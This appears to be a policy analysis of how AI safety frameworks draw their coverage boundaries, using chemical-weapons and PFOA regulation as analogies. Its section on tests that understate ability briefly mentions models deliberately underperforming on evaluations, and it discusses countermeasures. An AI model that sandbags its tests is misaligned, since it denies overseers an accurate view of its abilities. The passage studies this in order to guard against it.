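The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and the chemicals used to make them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Because the treaty's central ban relies on this criterion instead of a list, it covers chemicals invented after governments negotiated the treaty.

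The types and quantities of chemicals must also be consistent with the permitted purpose, so inspectors can check more than what the owner says. If a factory needs 2 tonnes of a toxic chemical a year for its products but keeps 50 tonnes in a warehouse, inspectors have reason to ask why.

The Convention's lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit. These checks cover fewer chemicals than the ban does because inspectors could not monitor every toxic chemical. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules because industry uses so much of it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. International investigators have concluded that Syrian government forces used it this way.

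In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent that the schedules did not list. The member states then added entries to the schedules for the first time in November 2019, and the additions took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. The agent had been illegal all along because of the general purpose criterion, so the additions only brought it under the system of declarations and inspections. Under a treaty that banned only listed chemicals, it would have been legal until June 2020.

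One weakness of the criterion is that officials have to infer a chemical's purpose from quantities, equipment, documents and behaviour, whereas they can identify the chemical itself in a laboratory. Before an attack, the owner can often offer an innocent explanation. Inspectors cannot work out where to look from a broad definition of what is illegal, and that definition did not prevent the attacks in Salisbury or Syria.

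### What carries over to AI

Chemical regulators can identify and weigh a substance. Two competent laboratories that test the same drum will normally agree on whether it contains PFOA and how much. Testers of an AI model have to elicit its abilities with good instructions, tools or further training. If the model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have tried hard enough. A chemical also keeps its properties when it changes hands, while further training can change a model's abilities. Moonshot more than doubled Kimi K3's score on its hacking test with further training alone, so readers would have learned little about K3.1 Pro from an entry for K3 on a list of safe models.

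The PFOA programme suggests a way to deal with this, because it also covered precursors, which are chemicals that were not PFOA but could turn into it. An open-weight model is similar if a competent attacker could cheaply train it to be dangerous, which is why OpenAI tested a deliberately altered version of gpt-oss as well as the one it planned to release. A framework that covered only the model as released would miss this risk.

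Training compute is the closest thing AI has to tonnage, since developers can count it. But chemical rules exempt small quantities partly because a small quantity can usually do only limited damage. That reasoning does not apply to small models, because anyone with the weights can copy one a million times for almost nothing, without adding to its training compute.

Self-selection will be at least as hard to handle in AI as it was in chemicals. The developers with safety frameworks include most of those with the strongest models, so they could have more serious incidents than other developers even if their frameworks work well. There are also far too few developers for the statistical methods that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used on thousands of plants. Researchers could still use legally required reports, as they did in chemicals. They were able to evaluate Responsible Care only because the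 law made non-members report their emissions too. King and Lenox thought that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. California's duty to report serious incidents applies to frontier developers below the revenue threshold as well as to large ones, so it could eventually provide a small part of the data needed for AI.

The general purpose criterion is harder to apply to AI because it depends on what a chemical's owner intends to do with it. It would cover someone who trains a model to attack hospitals, but most AI developers have no such intent, and the same model can help one customer repair software and another break into it. A catch-all rule for developers would therefore have to depend on what a model can do or what its developer can foresee, both of which are harder to establish than what a warehouse contains.

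## Ways to draw the boundary, tested on the cases

Bommasani and colleagues sort the proxies a coverage boundary can use into four kinds: facts about the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's test results, and its impact, such as how many people use it. They advise policymakers to start with the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to spare start-ups can reasonably use headcount or revenue, while a rule against misuse of a dangerous ability should use tests of that ability. Most safety frameworks have the second purpose, which is a reason to base their boundaries on tests.

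Timing complicates this, because it makes little sense to demand careful handling of training data from a developer that learns only after release that the rule applied to it.

### The plain compute line

A single compute threshold avoids the timing problem, and Heim and Koessler still consider training compute the most suitable metric available. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden stays small if the threshold rises over time, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives a reason not to replace the threshold with tests, which find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. A compute threshold also covers a large model with an ability nobody expected.

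The main difficulty with the compute threshold is still that it covers more small companies if it stays fixed and misses more small, efficient models if it rises. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy analyst Dean Ball showed how fast models shrink. GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, and eighteen months after its launch, models with 8 billion matched the original on key benchmarks. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also expects compute to quickly become a poor proxy. Bommasani and colleagues would use it only as an easy first filter. The seven designs below replace the threshold or add to it.

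### Cheap tests for every model

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest running each model on a few existing benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, then comparing a weighted average of its scores with that of a reference model. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. In an earlier study they cite, three such combinations explained 97% of the variation, so a few tests can provide most of the information that a longer list would.

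An average benchmark score measures ability instead of an ingredient of it, and developers usually run such benchmarks anyway. But an average can miss a model that is strong in only one field. Suppose science and programming count equally and the reference model scores 50 and 70, an average of 60. A hacking model that scores 30 and 86 averages 58 and is not covered, although it programs much better than the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues also let a model skip the remaining tests if it does badly on one, which saves money but could exempt the hacking model after a single science test. They were trying to identify generally advanced models, as EU law requires. A safety framework would need to add a short test in each dangerous field.

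In a voluntary setting the developer would run the tests and an auditor would repeat some of them.

### Within a year of the best

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition covers a model that outperforms everything that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum could apply this definition on its members' behalf by publishing a list of reference models.

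The one-year grace period avoids much of the argument about which model is best. For example, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o, a leading model eleven months earlier, so OpenAI could hardly have argued that GPT-4.1 was too weak to be covered. The Forum's version is also easier for outsiders to check, because a rival's secret models don't affect the threshold.

But a dangerous model still drops out eventually, though later than under the Seoul definition. The number of models covered also depends on the pace of progress. If the best score rises from 60 to 90 in a year, every model above 60 is covered, but if it rises from 88 to 90, only models above 88 are. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. It also limits its proposal to closed models, because auditors of open models would not always face the same access problems and would have quite different safeguards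 and governance to assess.

### Any of several tests

The EU AI Act puts a model in its strictest class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. *Annex XIII* of the Act lists criteria for designation, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. Designation helps with models that nobody foresaw.

Which tests a framework uses matters as much as how many it uses. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* examines the number of users, which may be a good guide to harms that grow with popularity but is close to zero for a model in internal use.

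Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would cover a developer that builds models with more than 10^25 FLOP *and* either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a laboratory with billions from investors and no sales, a kind of developer that California mostly exempts. The compute test would still leave out anyone who builds only small models.

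A company is unlikely to designate itself, so someone else has to do it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes an industry body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Membership would start at 10^26 FLOP, and entrants "plainly structured to evade the rules" could be designated case by case. Thomas wants membership to be compulsory. A voluntary body could only invite a developer to join and, if the developer refused, publish the refusal.

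### Graded tiers

A framework can set several boundaries instead of one, with heavier duties at each. In a study for the Commission, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend the more rigorous and costly safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest of its four levels of audit assurance for frontier AI generally, and the next level up for the companies closest to the state of the art.

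A tiered framework can apply a brief test to many models while imposing little on most of them. But a dangerous model that the brief test misses never gets the full one. Developers could run the brief test themselves and leave the full test to auditors.

### The whole developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would cover companies instead of models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

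They mainly argue that many dangers do not come from any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to vet new staff. It might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together even if neither is alone. They contrast drugs with banks, saying that a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, while a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

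This design also avoids the question of when an update becomes a new model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new ability in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and would report big decisions in between. It would gain nothing by calling a launch "experimental" or splitting one large improvement into five small ones.

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already see through such arrangements in company, labour and banking law, and that with so few frontier developers an attempt would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they "do not have any very good answer" for those developers.

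A developer could adopt this design now by writing its framework to cover all its models and research. Auditors would then examine the whole organisation, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

### Adding up the pieces

Anti-avoidance rules count a model together with its later versions, a company with its affiliates, and a student model with its teacher, to stop developers from avoiding coverage by separating them. Ball's newsletter gives a simple example of why such rules are needed. Some American proposals would have required data centres to check the identity of any customer renting enough computing power for a very large model. A customer who split a run of 10^26 operations evenly among four data centres would use only 2.5 × 10^25 at each.

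California's vetoed SB 1047 had a rule of this kind for modified models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill treated a fine-tuned covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It put copies with smaller changes in a separate category.

The drawback is complexity. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that any such rule must answer. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? Is a model that keeps learning while people use it still in training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does using that design make the next model covered too? Different states could give different answers. In a voluntary setting, an industry body would have to write one set of accounting rules, and auditors would need developers' records to apply them.

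### Revision on a fixed date

All these designs go out of date, so the last design requires somebody to re-examine the boundary on a schedule. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest every six months, and Anthropic at least once a year. Bommasani and colleagues want the reviewers to be able to replace the metric as well as its value.

Reviewers also need to know whether a compute line is meant to keep the number of covered companies small or the level of danger constant. They would raise the line as computing gets cheaper for the first aim, and lower it as training becomes more efficient for the second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes lowering the line based on benchmark scores. If a score that used to require 10^25 FLOP now requires 4 × 10^24, the line falls to the new figure. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have done something similar automatically, by covering models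 expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The final version dropped the clause.

A review date guarantees that a framework will be reviewed, but the review may not improve it. OpenAI published a new version of its framework the day after it launched GPT-4.1, and the new version still had no numerical definition of "frontier". Thomas would have the supervising agency set the threshold instead of the industry body, because the body's members gain or lose depending on where it falls. Voluntary frameworks have no supervising agency, but a developer could name an outside panel and promise to publish its advice.

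### One laboratory under every design

Suppose a laboratory has no revenue and spends $200 million of its investors' money a year. It uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a model from an open-weight teacher that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The distilled model is sixteen months behind the best in general ability but close to the best at hacking, and only the laboratory's staff use it. There are also fifty small developers with harmless models. A cheap screen, including a hacking test, costs $20,000, and a full set of tests costs $1 million. All the figures are invented, and every developer has agreed to follow whichever rule applies.

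| Design | Is the laboratory covered? | When? | Cost to the harmless developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line at 10^25 | No | | 3 full tests: $3 million |
| Cheap tests for all | Yes | End of training | 50 screens, 5 full tests: $6 million |
| Within a year of the best (general ability) | No | | 4 full tests: $4 million |
| Compute, a dangerous test result, or designation | Yes, if it tests for hacking or somebody reports it | Uncertain | 4 full tests: $4 million |
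| Graded tiers, with a screen above 10^24 | Yes | End of training | 30 screens, 3 full tests: $3.6 million |
| Developers spending over $1 billion | No | | Nothing |
| Compute line, counting the teacher | Yes, at 4.2 × 10^25 | Start of training | 23 full tests: $23 million |
| Compute line, lowered to 5 × 10^24 at a yearly review | Yes | Up to a year late | 9 full tests: $9 million |

The answer in the third row would be different under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, because that definition accepts tests of high-risk abilities as an alternative to general benchmarks. Whether a definition based on a time lag covers a specialist depends on a few words in it.

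Counting the teacher gives the earliest warning but costs the most, because twenty of the harmless developers have also distilled large models. If crossing that line triggers only the screen, the cost falls to $3.4 million for 3 full tests and 20 screens, plus a full test for any developer the screen flags. The laboratory knows before training that it will be screened, so it can plan for the result.

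Spending is the wrong test for this laboratory only because it is small. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year would be covered from its first day, whatever it trained.

### The designs and the six AI cases

The next table covers one model from each of the AI cases, on the assumption that its developer has joined the framework. The lagging model is the one from the discussion of the Seoul pledge, released in August 2026 but only as capable as the best models of February 2025. The last two designs repair an existing boundary, so the table adds them to whatever rule applied in each case.

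| Design | Lagging model (pledges) | GPT-4.1 (launches) | Mythos Preview (internal use) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | Distilled student (EU) | Laboratory without sales (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tests | Yes, if the reference model stays fixed | Yes | Yes, once trained | Yes | If it scores high enough | Yes, once trained |
| Within a year | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if open models count | If it is good enough | If its model is near the best |
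| Any of several tests | Yes, through a danger test | Perhaps, by designation | Yes | Yes, through a hacking test | Through a danger test or designation | Yes, through compute |
| Graded tiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole developer | If the developer is large | Yes | Yes, before training | Depends on Moonshot's spending | If the developer is large | Yes, if it spends $1 billion a year |
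| Adding up the pieces | No | No | No change | No rule to repair | Yes | Only if a large investor counts as an affiliate |
| Fixed revision | Only if reviewers drop the relative definition | No | No; later versions narrowed the clause | No rule to repair | If the line falls far enough | If legislators act |

Graded tiers cover all six cases, but coverage may require only a check costing $20,000. They cover Mythos Preview and the laboratory without sales only if the lowest tier begins before staff use the model. Covering the whole developer works best where the dispute was about a model's label or stage, as with GPT-4.1 and Mythos Preview, and worst where the developer may be small. Anti-avoidance rules do little beyond fixing the specific problem they were written for.

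Gemini 2.5 Pro is missing from the table because nobody doubted that it was a frontier model. Google and its critics disagreed about whether an experimental launch triggered the company's reporting commitments. Regular reports like those Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, covering everything a company is running, would have made that question less important.

Assuming that everyone has joined makes all the designs look better than they are, especially in the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot had signed nothing. Thomas addresses this by putting the duty on whoever offers an open-weight model to American customers. A supervisor would test such models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared. Cloud companies could agree to host only models that had passed a common set of tests. This would cover most business users, but not someone who downloads the weights and runs them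 privately.

### Burden on small developers

Small companies have the best reason to complain about tests that apply to everyone. At the chip prices used for the California example, the hypothetical laboratory's training run would cost about $6.7 million. A $20,000 screen adds 0.3% to that, and a full set of tests adds 15%. Small companies therefore have little reason to object to the screen, but good reason to object to sending every distilled model straight to full testing.

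Exempting harmless models quickly also helps. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant rapid exemptions. The EU's route is harder. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that if a developer's challenge fails, its model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it first met the conditions.

### Discretion and favouritism

Whoever controls designation, exemptions or revisions can use them to favour friends. The American testing framework shows why this worries people. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Nolan, the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The advocacy group ARI (2026) complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

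Removing all discretion would mean going back to a fixed number and the gaps it leaves. Anthropic proposes limiting discretion instead. The agency would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard, could act only on a listed set of violations, and might have to go to court first. Anthropic has an interest in restraining such an agency, but its smaller competitors would get the same protection. A voluntary body could copy the first two limits and publish its reasons for each decision. Thomas would also give independent members a majority on the board.

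### Tests that understate ability

A model may fail a test because the testers did not try hard enough, because the developer wanted it to fail, or because the model deliberately underperformed. This weakens every design that uses test results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises setting thresholds with a margin of safety, as Google does with its alert thresholds. With such a margin, some harmless models will get safeguards they do not need. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measures against deliberate underperformance and suggest keeping some benchmarks private.

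A margin doesn't help if nobody runs the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a boundary based on dangerous results would reward developers for not looking for them. A duty to test that depends on compute or spending avoids this, which is the best argument for keeping a compute line, even a low one. This is also why, in the invented example, the entry in the fourth row of the table is "if it tests for hacking" and the entry in the fifth is just "yes".

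### A false sense of security

Coverage means only that some promises apply, but the more complete a boundary looks, the more likely people are to assume that everything inside it is safe. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it. ARI is campaigning for a binding federal law, so it has reason to stress these failures, but the changes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks support at least part of its claim.

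Raman and colleagues argue that thresholds should be "good, not perfect", because waiting for better evidence leaves no threshold in the meantime. That is a fair reply to people who would rather have no boundary than a flawed one, but it does not help a hospital that reads "audited" on a product and asks nothing further. For that problem, *Frontier AI Auditing* more practically suggests that each audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true, for example because the developer has changed the model.
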